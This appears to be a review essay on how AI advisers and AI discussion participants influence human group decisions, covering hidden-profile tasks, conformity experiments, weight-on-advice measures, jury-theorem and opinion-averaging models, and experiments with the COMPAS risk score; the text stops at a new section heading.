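# How AI participants change the decisions of human groups

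## How groups reach decisions and how an AI can take part

In AI-assisted group decision-making, several people use an AI system to help them settle a question together. The group may be a hiring committee, a jury, a team of doctors or a company board. The AI may be a statistical program that predicts one outcome, or a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, which can follow a discussion and write replies. The AI can give the group an answer, join the discussion, lead it or argue with the members. Researchers study how each of these roles changes what the group decides, and whether it improves the decision.

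Suppose a manager, an engineer and a recruiter on a hiring panel must choose between two finalists, A and B. The company's software ranks B first. The software is an *AI adviser*, meaning that it gives the group a recommendation but does not discuss or vote. Before the ranking arrives, the engineer reads the files and writes down a preference for A. This is an *independent judgment*, which a person forms and records before learning the AI's answer or the other members' views. The manager sees the ranking before reading the files and, influenced by it, rates B higher than the files warrant. This is *anchoring*, in which an early answer influences later judgments more than its value as evidence justifies. When the engineer sees the ranking, he or she drops A only because the AI ranked B first. This is *deference*, which means adopting the AI's answer in place of one's own because it is the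 AI's. The recruiter still thinks A is better but says nothing after seeing both colleagues side with the software's ranking. This is *suppressed dissent*, disagreement that a member holds but does not voice. The panel hires B, and the minutes record no disagreement.

B may still be the right choice, and if the software usually ranks well, the engineer may have been wise to defer to it. But three people have signed a decision based on roughly one opinion, when the company convened a panel to get more than one.

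### What a group can do that its members cannot

Groups are valuable partly because their members' errors cancel out. If three panel members each pick the better of two finalists 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority picks the better one about 78% of the time. The gain depends on that independence. *Correlated errors* are mistakes that several judges make together because they share a source, a model or the same evidence. If all three panel members copy the same ranking, their majority is exactly as accurate as that ranking.

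A group can also pool facts. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives the example of three people judging a suspect. All three know the same two incriminating facts, and each knows one exonerating fact that the others don't. Each person alone sees two facts against the suspect and one in favor, and leans toward guilt, so they convict if they vote separately. If they share all their facts first, they find three exonerating facts and two incriminating ones, and they may well acquit.

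These two advantages conflict. People have to talk to pool their facts, but when they talk they start to copy one another, so their errors cancel less well than if they had judged separately.

### Hidden profiles and early agreement

Psychologists call a task like the suspect case a *hidden profile*, meaning that members can identify the best option only by pooling facts that each holds privately. A hiring panel can easily face one. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* describes a version with three judges and two candidates, in which all the judges know A's few weaknesses and B's few strengths, and the remaining facts are divided among them.

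| | A's strengths | A's weaknesses | B's strengths | B's weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known to each member alone | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Known to the three together | 6 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

Every member walks in preferring B, for good reasons, and every member is wrong.

*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) reported the experiment that started this line of work. Groups of four students chose among three invented candidates for student body president. The best candidate's full profile had eight attractive traits, and each rival's had four. When every member read the full profiles, 83% of groups chose the best candidate. When each member saw only two of the best candidate's eight traits, the group still had all eight between them, but 18% of groups chose that candidate. The experimenters had warned everyone that other members might have different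 information. In one version, support for one of the weaker candidates rose from 61% of members before the discussion to 75% after it.

Stasser and Titus explain this with two biases in what people bring up. A fact that four people know is more likely to be mentioned than a fact that one person knows, because any of the four could mention it. People also tend to mention facts that support the candidate they already prefer. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, found the same bias toward shared facts in three-person groups deciding which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. They also found that only the amount of unshared information discussed affected the quality of the decision. According to a meta-analysis of 65 studies by Lu and colleagues, cited in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, groups are eight times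 less likely to reach the best decision in a hidden profile than when everyone has all the facts.

An AI ranking that goes to the whole panel adds to the information its members share. On Stasser and Titus's account, the panel should discuss it a lot, and if it favours B, members who already lean towards B can cite it as further support.

Groups also stop discussing too early. Members often start by comparing preferences and bargain from there before they have shared the facts. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) gave 135 three-person groups a personnel case with four applicants. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong favourite hardly ever found the best applicant. Groups that began divided found the best applicant significantly more often, even when nobody's first choice was right, mainly because they discussed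 the case more intensively. Stasser and Titus had looked for the same benefit and not found it (12% of their divided groups succeeded, against 24% of the others), but their method of creating disagreement only partly worked, whereas the 2006 study manipulated disagreement directly. If initial disagreement is this useful, an adviser that brings everyone to the same first choice may do harm even when it adds information.

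Early agreement in groups is popularly called groupthink, after a theory that the psychologist Irving Janis published in 1972. He held that close-knit groups under stress, cut off from outside experts and led by someone with a declared preference, seek agreement so hard that they stop examining their options. The symptoms he described include self-censorship, pressure on dissenters and an illusion of unanimity, according to The Psychologist. The evidence for the full theory is poor. In *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, Turner and Pratkanis (1998) counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies in 25 years. None supported the whole chain from causes through symptoms to bad decisions, and few experiments produced the bad decisions at all. Groupthink is therefore best treated as a loose label, though the evidence for self-censorship is stronger because the experiments on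 conformity bear on it directly.

### Conformity

Asch (1955), in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, seated one real subject among accomplices and asked everyone to say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. People working alone got this wrong less than 1% of the time. The accomplices all gave the same wrong answer on 12 of 18 rounds, and subjects went along with them 36.8% of the time on those rounds. About a quarter of the subjects never went along. *Manufacturing Pessimism* objects that the usual telling stresses the yielding and leaves out the resistance, which is fair, since most of the subjects' answers on the rigged rounds were correct. The effect has held up. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment with students in Bern, who went along 33% of the time, or 25% when they were paid one Swiss franc for each correct answer. On political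 questions, the share answering yes differed by an average of 38 percentage points depending on which answer the accomplices gave.

Asch's variations matter more for AI than his headline figure. A single opponent hardly moved anyone (3.6% errors), two opponents produced 13.6% and three 31.8%, and larger majorities added little. One truthful partner cut errors to a quarter of the rate under a unanimous majority. Even a partner who gave a worse answer than the majority reduced them to 9%, so part of the benefit came from breaking the unanimity. An AI might therefore act as a third opponent if it sides with two colleagues, or as a partner if it sides with the lone dissenter, provided that people give its answer any weight.

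People yield for different reasons. Some of Asch's subjects concluded that the group was right, while others took their disagreement for a personal defect and tried to hide it. Deutsch and Gerard, in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, also from 1955, distinguished *informational influence*, which leads a person to accept what others say as evidence about reality, from *normative influence*, which leads a person to conform to what others expect. An AI ranking can exert informational influence. Few people seek approval from a ranking, but it can still add to normative pressure by strengthening the side that colleagues have already taken. In the hiring panel, better data on the software's accuracy might help the engineer, who thinks the AI knows more, but it would do little for the recruiter, who doesn't want to be the awkward one.

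Deutsch and Gerard varied Asch's set-up to separate the two. Subjects who sat with the accomplices made an average of 7.08 errors out of 24. Subjects behind partitions, who saw the supposed answers of others as lights on a panel, made 5.92. When the experimenters told people behind partitions that they belonged to a team, and that the most accurate teams would win theatre tickets, they made 12.47. This result is worrying for committees, which are also teams with a common goal.

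Errors fell most when subjects wrote their own answer on a sheet of paper before hearing the others. These subjects averaged 1.67 errors face to face, even though they didn't sign the sheet and threw it away afterwards. This result is the main experimental reason for collecting independent judgments before a discussion. However, the majority was wrong on every round that counted, so the experiment doesn't show whether people who have committed themselves also resist a majority, or an adviser, that is right.

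### The parts an AI can play

*Who Does What?* (Chappidi, Singh and Krauze, 2026) reviews 113 papers on decisions people make with language models and sorts the models' jobs into 17 roles. Many of these roles involve one person and one model, such as giving a second opinion or explaining a prediction. Among the roles for groups, the review lists 11 papers in which the model builds consensus and only two in which it supports a minority opinion.

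The simplest arrangement is an AI adviser, like the one on the hiring panel. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) used one in an experiment on criminal risk, reported in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*. Three people read a defendant's profile, and each predicted alone whether the defendant would reoffend within two years. They then saw a statistical model's prediction, discussed the case and gave final answers. The majority answer became the group's decision.

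An *AI member* takes part in the discussion as one of the group, with or without a vote. On the hiring panel, it would be a fourth participant that argues that B has the better record and answers the engineer's objections. Its vote could create or break a tie, but even without one it can produce *steering*, a shift in the group's decision caused by the AI's part in the discussion.

An *AI facilitator* manages a group's discussion without being asked for its own answer. It summarises, prompts quiet members and raises alternatives. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) built one for three-person groups picking the best of three faculty candidates in a text chat. The task was a hidden profile, in which each member's facts pointed to a different candidate. The researchers withheld the candidates' ratings from the LLM so that it could not deliberately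 push for the right answer. A facilitator in an ordinary company would often have the files on the options under discussion, and could sway the group just by what it includes in a summary.

A *devil's advocate* is a participant, human or AI, assigned to argue against a position regardless of what it believes. Chiang and colleagues note that people in this role argue without conviction and may worry about their standing in the group. In the criminal-risk experiment, an LLM took the role and argued against either the majority's view or the statistical model's prediction. An LLM told to object is no more sincere than a person told to do the same, but using one means that no colleague has to risk their standing.

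Real systems combine these roles. The facilitator in the faculty experiment played devil's advocate whenever the group seemed to agree too fast, and the groups in the criminal-risk experiment had both an adviser and an advocate.

### How researchers measure an AI's influence

For choices, the usual measure is *reliance*, the share of decisions in which the final answer matches the AI's. Say the panel makes 20 hiring decisions with the software's help, and the software is right in 14 of them. The panel follows it in 12 of those 14 cases and in 4 of the 6 where it is wrong, so reliance is 16 out of 20, or 80%. That figure doesn't separate the panel's two kinds of error. The panel rejected correct advice twice (*under-reliance*) and followed incorrect advice four times (*over-reliance*). Chiang and colleagues score the two separately because a group that simply agreed with the AI more often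 would reduce under-reliance but increase over-reliance.

For numbers there is a finer measure, the *weight on advice*:

$$\text{weight on advice} = \frac{\text{final} - \text{initial}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial}}$$

If the manager first proposes a salary of 100,000, the software suggests 140,000 and the manager settles on 112,000, the weight is 12,000/40,000, or 0.3. A weight of 0 means the manager ignored the advice, and 1 means the manager adopted it fully. Occasionally someone moves past the advice, and researchers commonly record the weight as 1, as *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* explains.

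A weight of 0.3 is typical. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found that people moved 32% of the way toward advice that seemed poor, 37% toward advice of no marked quality and 48% toward advice that seemed good. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* reviews two likely reasons why people give their own view too much weight: they anchor on their own first estimate, and they know their own reasons but not the adviser's. Anchoring can therefore raise or lower an AI's influence, depending partly on whose answer comes first. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* repeats Soll and Larrick's warning that an average can hide differences in how people respond. If ten people average 0.3, each may have moved 30% of the way, or three may have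 adopted the advice and seven ignored it.

A group can agree with an AI without being influenced by it. For example, if a hiring panel and an AI work separately, each picks the better of two finalists 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, they will agree in 68% of cases (both right in 64% and both wrong in 4%). A researcher who saw only the final choices and counted agreement as reliance would record 68% reliance, even though the panel never consulted the AI. If the panel and the AI use the same CVs, their errors will correlate and they will agree more often.

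Recording independent judgments solves part of the problem, because researchers can then look only at cases where a person and the AI began with different answers. The weight on advice can't be calculated in the other cases, since its formula divides by zero when the advice equals the first answer. *Belief Revision and Delusions* dropped 2.33% of its answers for this reason. But an engineer who moves from A to B during a meeting may have listened to the manager rather than the software. To separate the two influences, an experiment needs comparison groups that hold the same discussion without the AI contribution being studied. In the criminal-risk experiment, the control groups also received the statistical model's prediction and lacked only the devil's advocate, so the comparison measures the effect of the advocate but not that of the prediction.

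None of these measures detects suppressed dissent. To find it, researchers have to ask people in private after the meeting and compare their answers with what they said aloud. The recruiter, for example, said nothing when the group chose B but would write down A if asked in private.

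## What mathematical models predict when a group gains an AI voice

### The jury theorem

The oldest mathematical result about group decisions is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that an odd number of people vote on a question with two possible answers, that each is right with the same probability, and that their errors are independent. If that probability is above one half, the majority is right more often than any one member, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. When each member is right 70% of the time, a majority vote is right 92% of the time in a group of 11 and 98% of the time in a group of 25. If members are right less than half the time, bigger groups do worse.

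Most of this depends on independence, which fails if the members have all read the same flattering reference or copied the same adviser.

Take a committee of five, each right 70% of the time. The probability that exactly *k* of them are right is

$$P(k) = \binom{5}{k}\, 0.7^{k}\, 0.3^{5-k}$$

This gives a 30.9% chance that exactly three members are right, a 36.0% chance that exactly four are, and a 16.8% chance that all five are. The majority is right in all three cases, so its accuracy is the sum, 83.7%.

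Now the committee gains an AI that is right 80% of the time and makes its errors independently of theirs. It deserves more than one vote, and the odds show how many. When errors are independent, a vote from a judge who is right with probability *p* multiplies the odds in favour of that answer by *p*/(1 − *p*). For a human member this factor is 70/30, or 2.33, and for the AI it is 80/20, or 4. Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, so each vote should count in proportion to its log-odds:

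$$\frac{\ln 4}{\ln 2.33} = \frac{1.386}{0.847} \approx 1.64 \text{ human votes}$$

With a weight of 1.64, the AI can overturn a 3–2 majority among the humans but not a 4–1 majority. The humans split 3–2 in 44.1% of cases, and their majority is right in only 70% of those. Letting the AI decide these cases raises accuracy on them to 80%, which adds 4.4 points to the group's overall accuracy and brings it to 88.1%. Any weight between one and three votes gives the same result, so the committee doesn't need to know the AI's accuracy exactly.

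Suppose instead that the members see the AI's answer before voting, and each independently copies it with probability one half. When the AI is right, each member is right with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85, and the majority is right 97.34% of the time. When the AI is wrong, each member is right with probability 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, and the majority is right 23.52% of the time. Overall:

$$0.8 \times 97.34\% + 0.2 \times 23.52\% \approx 82.6\%$$

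The group is now slightly less accurate than it was without the AI, even though each member's accuracy has risen from 70% to 75%. Five independent members at 75% would reach 89.6% as a group, so correlated errors lower the group's accuracy by seven percentage points. If all five members always copy the AI, the group matches the AI's accuracy of 80%.

A little copying helps the group, whose accuracy peaks at about 84.8% when members copy the AI a bit less than a fifth of the time. At that rate, the AI's information influences the vote without dominating it. Above a copying rate of about 38%, the group would be better off without the AI.

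The damage also depends on the AI being more accurate than any single member but less accurate than the five together. The table repeats the calculation for stronger AIs. The committee alone is still right 83.7% of the time.

| AI's own accuracy | AI votes separately, weighted by log-odds | Each member copies with probability one half | All members copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 88.1% | 82.6% | 80.0% |
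| 90% | 92.5% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 95% | 95.6% | 93.6% | 95.0% |

When the AI is right 95% of the time, a committee whose members carelessly copy it still outperforms the unaided committee by ten percentage points. Members' independent votes add only 0.6 points to the AI's own accuracy, so the argument for protecting their independence is weaker on tasks where the AI is much more accurate than they are.

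### Repeated averaging

A vote happens once, whereas people in a meeting hear one another and adjust repeatedly. The statistician Morris DeGroot proposed the standard model of this in 1974. Each member starts with a numerical estimate, and in every round replaces it with a weighted average of everyone's current estimates:

$$x_i(t+1) = \sum_j w_{ij}\, x_j(t)$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the weight that member *i* gives to member *j*, and each member's weights add up to 1. If everyone listens to everyone at least a little, the estimates converge on an average of the starting values, with the most weight on the members who get the most attention.

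When group members repeatedly average their opinions, a participant who never updates can pull everyone else to its position. Suppose five managers start with an average salary proposal of 100,000, and the company's software recommends 140,000. In each round, every manager puts a weight of 0.1 on the software's figure and 0.9 on the managers' current average, so the gap between the managers and the software shrinks by a tenth. The managers average about 116,000 after five rounds and about 136,000 after 22, and they eventually approach 140,000. With a smaller weight on the software, they would still approach 140,000, but more slowly. If the software also revised its figure, and all six participants weighted one another equally, they would settle at about 106,700.

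This description fits an AI adviser that displays one fixed number throughout a meeting well, but it might not fit an AI member built on a language model, which can revise its answer in response to objections.

Real meetings end long before round 22, and people also hold on to their first opinions. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen's later version of the model accounts for those first opinions by giving each person's starting estimate a permanent weight. If the managers put a weight of 0.1 on the software's estimate, 0.3 on their own first estimates and 0.6 on the current average, they settle at 110,000, a quarter of the way to the software's figure. In this version, how far an unchanging AI moves the group depends on how firmly people hold to their initial judgments, which is one reason to have them form those judgments before they see its answer.

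### Speaking order

In DeGroot's model, all members update at the same time. *Anchoring as a Structural Bias of Deliberation*, by Rafiee Rad, Braun and Roy, instead simulates members speaking in turn, as people do in a meeting. The simulated groups had between 3 and 99 members, who each started with a random ranking of three options. One member at a time announced a ranking, and everyone else then moved towards it by an amount that depended on the speaker's weight in the group. Members spoke in the same order each round, for up to five rounds. The group then settled its ranking by majority vote on each pair of options.

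On average, speaking first brought the group's final ranking closer to the speaker's original one by 21.7% of the maximum possible distance, compared with 2.4% for having the highest weight. Weight mattered more than speaking order only in very small groups. In groups of three, the highest-weighted member's original ranking was the closest to the final one (ties included) in 63.6% of runs, compared with 54% for the first speaker's. Once groups reached seven members, the first speaker's was the closest more often. In groups of 51, the second speaker's advantage over the last speaker was about half the first speaker's, and order made no difference from the fifth position onwards.

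This happens because only the first speaker announces an opinion that the others haven't influenced. The second speaker has already moved towards the first, and the third has moved towards both, so later announcements partly repeat the first one.

Speaking first and having the highest weight reinforced each other. In groups of 23 or more, when the first speaker also had the highest weight, the group adopted that speaker's original ranking exactly. A first speaker with almost no weight gained nothing from going first. By analogy, an AI recommendation that opens a meeting should have a large effect if members trust it and very little otherwise.

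Rafiee Rad and colleagues call their agents fully rational because the agents make no errors and move no further than their willingness to compromise requires. This is a limited kind of rationality, since the agents exchange no reasons and never account for overlap between speakers' views. A careful listener would notice that the third speaker's view already contains some of the first speaker's and would discount it. The size of the effect also depends heavily on how much weight agents give others. When they gave others at most as much weight as themselves, the advantage of speaking first fell from 21.7 to 4.7 points on the main measure, though it was still about five times the advantage of having the highest weight.

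One remedy is for everyone to receive all the rankings at once. Rafiee Rad and colleagues consider this too idealised, since people can't avoid being influenced before everybody has spoken. But a committee can come close to it by collecting written rankings before anyone speaks, much as Deutsch and Gerard's subjects wrote down their answers before hearing the others.

### Counting the same evidence twice

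Discounting repeated evidence is hard even for one person with one AI. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each catch 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from either one means a 6.5% chance of disease. If both flag the patient and their evidence is independent, the chance is 83.1%. But if the AI has read the same scan and reproduced the doctor's impression, its flag adds nothing and the chance is still 6.5%. A doctor who treats that flag as independent evidence would estimate 83.1%, an error economists call *correlation neglect*.

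The same team's later work attracted attention in November 2026, when Zewe (2026), in *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, reported for MIT's news office that a more capable AI can make this problem worse. The underlying paper is by Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*. It models a person choosing between two answers, who adds the AI's log-odds to his or her own:

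$$\hat{\ell} = \ell_H + \hat{\beta}\, \ell_A$$

In the sum $\ell_H + \hat{\beta}\ell_A$, $\ell_H$ and $\ell_A$ are the log-odds that the person's evidence and the AI's evidence support, and $\hat{\beta}$ is the person's trust in the AI. At full trust ($\hat{\beta} = 1$), this sum is correct if the person's evidence and the AI's are independent. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. A person who ignores the overlap can do worse with the AI than alone when λ exceeds 1 − $\hat{\beta}$/2, which is one half at full trust.

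The paper's accuracy formula shows how large the harm can be. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time alone, and an AI whose only evidence is a third of that person's is right 62% of the time. If the person fully trusts the AI, their accuracy falls to 69%, because they count that third twice. If the AI improves until it has all of the person's evidence, their accuracy returns to 70%, because counting everything twice inflates their confidence but doesn't change their choice.

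A stronger AI makes the joint decision worse only over a range in which the AI is weaker than the person, and at full trust the loss is small. Beyond that range, further improvement helps. The press account omits this limit. Numerical estimates are more vulnerable because overconfidence alone makes them less accurate. In Amin and colleagues' version of the model, a person who receives an exact copy of their own evidence moves too far from the base rate. If the base rate and that evidence are equally informative, the expected squared error rises from 0.50 to 0.56.

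Kong and colleagues also tested the model on data from *ChatBench* (Chang, 2025), in which people answered multiple-choice questions alone and then with one of two language models from 2024. The results were far from the harmful case. Accuracy rose from 61% to 82% with AI help, and the estimated overlap was 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for the smaller Llama model. People gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved, and at that level of trust, overlap would have to exceed about 0.86 to do harm. Trusting the AI too little did have a downside, since people using GPT-4o were right 85% of the time, compared with 88% for GPT-4o alone.

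Committees may be more exposed than these individuals. If three colleagues each consult the same AI and then report their views, a listener who treats the reports as independent counts the AI's evidence three times. The MIT model describes only a single person, but its logic applies directly to this case.

Incentives can produce a similar result even when the person reasons correctly. *Working with AI* (Lagziel and Tsodikovich, 2024) models a decision-maker who wants to be right but may also find it worse to be wrong alone than to be wrong along with the AI. Suppose one of two answers is correct in 60% of cases, the person's own evidence is right 70% of the time, and being wrong alone is 2.3 times as bad as being wrong with the AI. By the paper's formulas, when the AI is just under 68% accurate, the person uses both sources and is right about 73% of the time. Once the AI passes 68%, the person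 does best by always copying it, and the person's accuracy drops to 68%. Just past that point, the person sometimes follows the AI while believing there is a 62% chance it is wrong.

### Learning from one another's hires

A hiring committee makes many decisions and sees how its past choices turned out. Economists call learning from other people's choices, results or conversation *social learning*. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, note that people who observe others' choices often start behaving alike. Gao and Bai (2025), in *Collective Bias Emerges Even from Rational Social Learning* (later retitled *Rational Social Learning Makes Group Hiring More Efficient and Biased*), found that rational social learning makes group hiring both more efficient and more biased.

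In the simulation, ten managers repeatedly hired from ten groups of candidates and saw whether each hire succeeded. Some managers learned only from their own hires, while others saw everyone's choices and results. The managers used Bayes' rule to update their beliefs about each group's success rate. In each round, they drew a plausible rate for every group from those beliefs and hired from the group with the highest draw, so groups they knew little about were still sometimes chosen.

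When one group really was better, managers who shared results found it about 170 rounds sooner than managers who learned alone, and had 2.1% more successes over 1,000 rounds. When all the groups were equally good, sharing did not increase successes, but more than half of the hires went to a small subset of groups and some groups got less than 1%. Managers who learned alone gave each group about 10% of their hires. The managers who shared results had all learned from the same few lucky early hires, and they then stopped trying the other groups, which might have corrected their impression.

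Gao and Bai found the same pattern with 2,000 people playing a 50-round version for bonuses. Sharing raised their earnings by 17% when one group was better. When all groups were equal, one group still received more than half of the final-round hires in over 78% of trials. Networks of ten GPT-4o agents concentrated their hiring the most, giving about 80% of their hires to one group under the same condition. Gao and Bai gave these agents prepared summaries of the results because the model was poor at numerical inference, so the 80% figure may not apply to newer models.

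An earlier modeling paper, *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (2020), explains why such a bias can last. If firms underestimate a minority group by chance and stop hiring from it, they never collect the data that would prove them wrong. Gao and Bai weakened the effect by making managers explore more or start with optimistic beliefs, but could not eliminate it. They did not put humans and AIs in the same group, but a single hiring tool that learns from every manager's results and advises all of them would connect the managers in much the same way as the fully shared network.

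### How much people copy

These models all take the amount of copying, trust or listening as an input. In the five-person committee, the AI helps if members copy it 20% of the time and does harm if they copy it 50% of the time, but no derivation can establish which rate is closer to the truth. The calculation also makes the crude assumption that people copy at random. Members who copied mainly when unsure, or when the AI's reasons were good, would do better than it suggests.

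Experiments with individuals differ widely on how much people rely on AI advice. People in the ChatBench data gave the AI too little weight, yet still sided with GPT-4o in 70% of disagreements. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people responded too little to AI predictions but also put in less effort when the AI was confident. The experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) used hard questions, chosen so that the AI's advice was wrong. Across five experiments with 3,132 participants, people with access to that advice were correct about a third as often as people without it, and they almost stopped declining to answer. Paying people for accuracy made them follow the advice less.

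All of these people decided alone, but a committee member may also hear the AI's answer from a colleague who has already adopted it. The copying rate therefore has to come from experiments on groups.

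## Experiments on how much weight groups give AI advice

Adding people to a decision could weaken or strengthen an AI adviser's influence. Each extra member brings an opinion that competes with the AI's, but might also adopt the AI's answer and argue for it. Several experiments have given the same advice to groups and to individuals, with conflicting results. The evidence is clearest for advice from other people.

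### Pairs discount human advice

Minson and Mueller (2012) found in *The Cost of Collaboration* that pairs give outside estimates less weight than individuals do. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Collaboration Can Breed Overconfidence*, they asked 252 people to estimate nine quantities, on topics such as US geography and commerce, either alone or with a partner. Participants then saw the estimates of another person or pair and could revise their own. Each round paid a $30 bonus, minus $1 for every percentage point of error.

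Individuals moved their estimates 32.3% of the way toward the advice, and pairs moved theirs 19.5%. Pairs were more confident in their estimates. Their initial estimates were marginally more accurate than those of individuals, but their revised estimates were not. If pairs had used the advice as much as individuals did, their final estimates would have been significantly more accurate.

It is harder to say whether the pairs were making a mistake. Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2013) objected that a pair should give an adviser less weight than an individual should. If three people hold independent and equally good opinions, each opinion deserves a third of the weight, so a pair should move a third of the way toward an adviser, whereas an individual should move halfway. By that standard, pairs were no more stubborn than individuals. Minson and Mueller (2013) replied that a pair's estimate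 is worth less than two independent ones. Their pairs had started talking without writing anything down, and the joint estimates were off by an average of 40.4 percentage points, compared with 34.4 for the average of two people's separate estimates. They calculated that a pair should have given an individual's advice 52.9% of the weight, rather than a third.

Schultze's team then ran three experiments with 799 university students. In the first, individuals moved 36% of the way toward the advice and pairs moved 23%. In the second and third, the team told some pairs to write down separate estimates before talking and let others talk immediately. Across all three experiments, the average error on the original nine questions was 14.2 points for pairs that wrote first, 15.3 for pairs that talked immediately and 16.2 for individuals. Talking immediately made pairs less accurate, as Minson and Mueller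 had argued, but the pairs didn't adjust for this. In the second experiment, they gave the advice a weight of 0.21, compared with 0.19 for pairs that wrote first. Pairs seem to act on a general belief that two people judge better than one, and not to notice when their conversation has produced little more than one opinion. Their extra confidence explained only about a tenth of the difference between the weight they gave advice and the weight individuals gave it.

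In all three experiments, the pairs' average weight was close to two thirds of the individuals'. The team proposed extending the pattern to a group of *N* people:

$$\text{group's weight on advice} = \frac{2}{N+1} \times \text{individual's weight on advice}$$

By this formula, if a manager alone would give the company's software a weight of 0.3, a committee of five such managers would give it 0.1. The experiments tested only pairs, so the figure for five is an extrapolation. The formula also treats the adviser as no more accurate than any one member, so a committee that followed it with a much more accurate AI would lose most of the benefit of its advice.

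### Groups follow a risk score more than individuals do

In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) found the opposite when the adviser was an AI. They used COMPAS, a commercial statistical program that several US states have used to score a defendant's risk of committing another crime. It predates the era of language models and gives no reasons for its scores.

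The researchers recruited 326 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Everyone first practised on eight defendants, with the COMPAS prediction on screen, and learned after each one whether the person had reoffended. COMPAS was right on five of the eight, and the participants did about as well. Then 93 people judged six more defendants alone, while 233 people judged them in 92 groups. Group members discussed each case in a text chat and had to agree on an answer before moving on. The researchers had planned groups of three, but dropouts left 43 groups with two members. No participant recorded an independent judgment of a defendant before seeing the AI's prediction.

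| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | 60% | 73% |
| Over-reliance (followed the AI when it was wrong) | 53% | 68% |
| Under-reliance (rejected the AI when it was right) | 37% | 24% |
| Accuracy | 55.3% | 57.8% |

The differences in all three kinds of reliance were statistically significant, but the difference in accuracy was not. Groups were 13 points more accurate than individuals when the AI was right and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. At those rates, a group does better than an individual only if the AI is right more than about 54% of the time. COMPAS was right on 57% of the defendants in the pool, so its accuracy was close to the point where extra reliance makes no difference. If people had behaved the same way with an AI that was right 80% of the time, groups would have been right in 67% of cases and individuals in 60%.

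A pilot study gives a rough estimate of how much of this reliance was coincidental agreement. People who judged the same defendants without the AI agreed with it only 42.3% of the time, well below either figure in the experiment. But the pilot tested only individuals, and no groups worked without the AI. The groups also got an extra reminder of the AI's prediction from a "risk analysis bot" message that opened every chat, which may explain some of the 13-point difference in reliance. Assignment was not fully random, because 22 of the 93 individuals had waited for a group and failed to get one, but the two sets of participants performed similarly in the practice round.

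### Why the groups gave in

In the chat logs, the AI seemed to gain influence in several ways. Many groups opened with its prediction and then argued about whether it made sense. Some members cited it to support a view they already held, or reminded colleagues of it. Some groups used it to break a tie. In one group, a member thought a man charged with stealing a car might reoffend, and another thought he would not. The third wrote, "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine." The first member went along with this, though still unsure.

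Tie-breaking alone could produce the whole difference, even if no member trusts the AI more in a group than alone. Suppose each member of a pair would follow the AI in 60% of cases, independently of the other. The two will agree on the AI's answer 36% of the time, agree on the opposite answer 16% of the time, and split 48% of the time. If they settle about three quarters of those splits in the AI's favour, they will follow the AI in 73% of cases. The calculation for groups of three gives nearly the same share. Splits were probably common, because at least a fifth of the people in the pilot disagreed with the majority on 80% of the defendants.

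Chiang and colleagues suggest that groups accept the AI's answer when members hold weak and conflicting opinions, and reject it when someone disagrees with confidence. In one chat, a member leaned towards the AI's prediction that a defendant would reoffend. A second member pointed out that the defendant's only earlier offence was a juvenile one, and this persuaded the others. When groups correctly overruled the AI, their members rated their confidence at 4.09 out of 5, compared with 3.81 for individuals who did the same. Individuals were much less confident when they disagreed with the AI than when they agreed with it, and groups showed no similar drop. Another member's agreement may make it easier to contradict an AI, much as a single partner made it easier for Asch's subjects to contradict a majority.

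If so, groups whose members think differently should follow the AI less. Some days earlier, the researchers had asked everyone to judge a separate set of defendants, and used the answers to measure how far race and the severity of the charge affected each person's predictions. In 13 groups, even the two most similar members leaned in opposing directions on at least one of these. Those groups followed the AI in 60% of cases, compared with 75% for the other 79 groups, but were not reliably more accurate. This is weak evidence, because 13 groups is few and the analysis was exploratory. Pairs also meet this definition of diversity more easily than groups of three, so the diverse groups may simply have included more pairs.

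Working in a group also changed how people assigned credit. After learning the outcomes, participants divided responsibility for each decision among everyone involved, including the AI. For correct decisions, group members gave the AI 96% of an equal share of the credit, while individuals gave it 89%. Group members also claimed less credit for themselves than individuals did. For wrong decisions, groups and individuals did not differ significantly in how they assigned blame, including to the AI, even though groups had followed bad advice more often.

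Heavier reliance on the AI's advice did not make the groups less fair by the study's measures, even though COMPAS wrongly predicted reoffending more often for Black defendants than for White ones. Individuals were 14 percentage points less accurate on Black defendants than on White ones, while groups were only 1.8 points less accurate.

### A contrary result with logic puzzles

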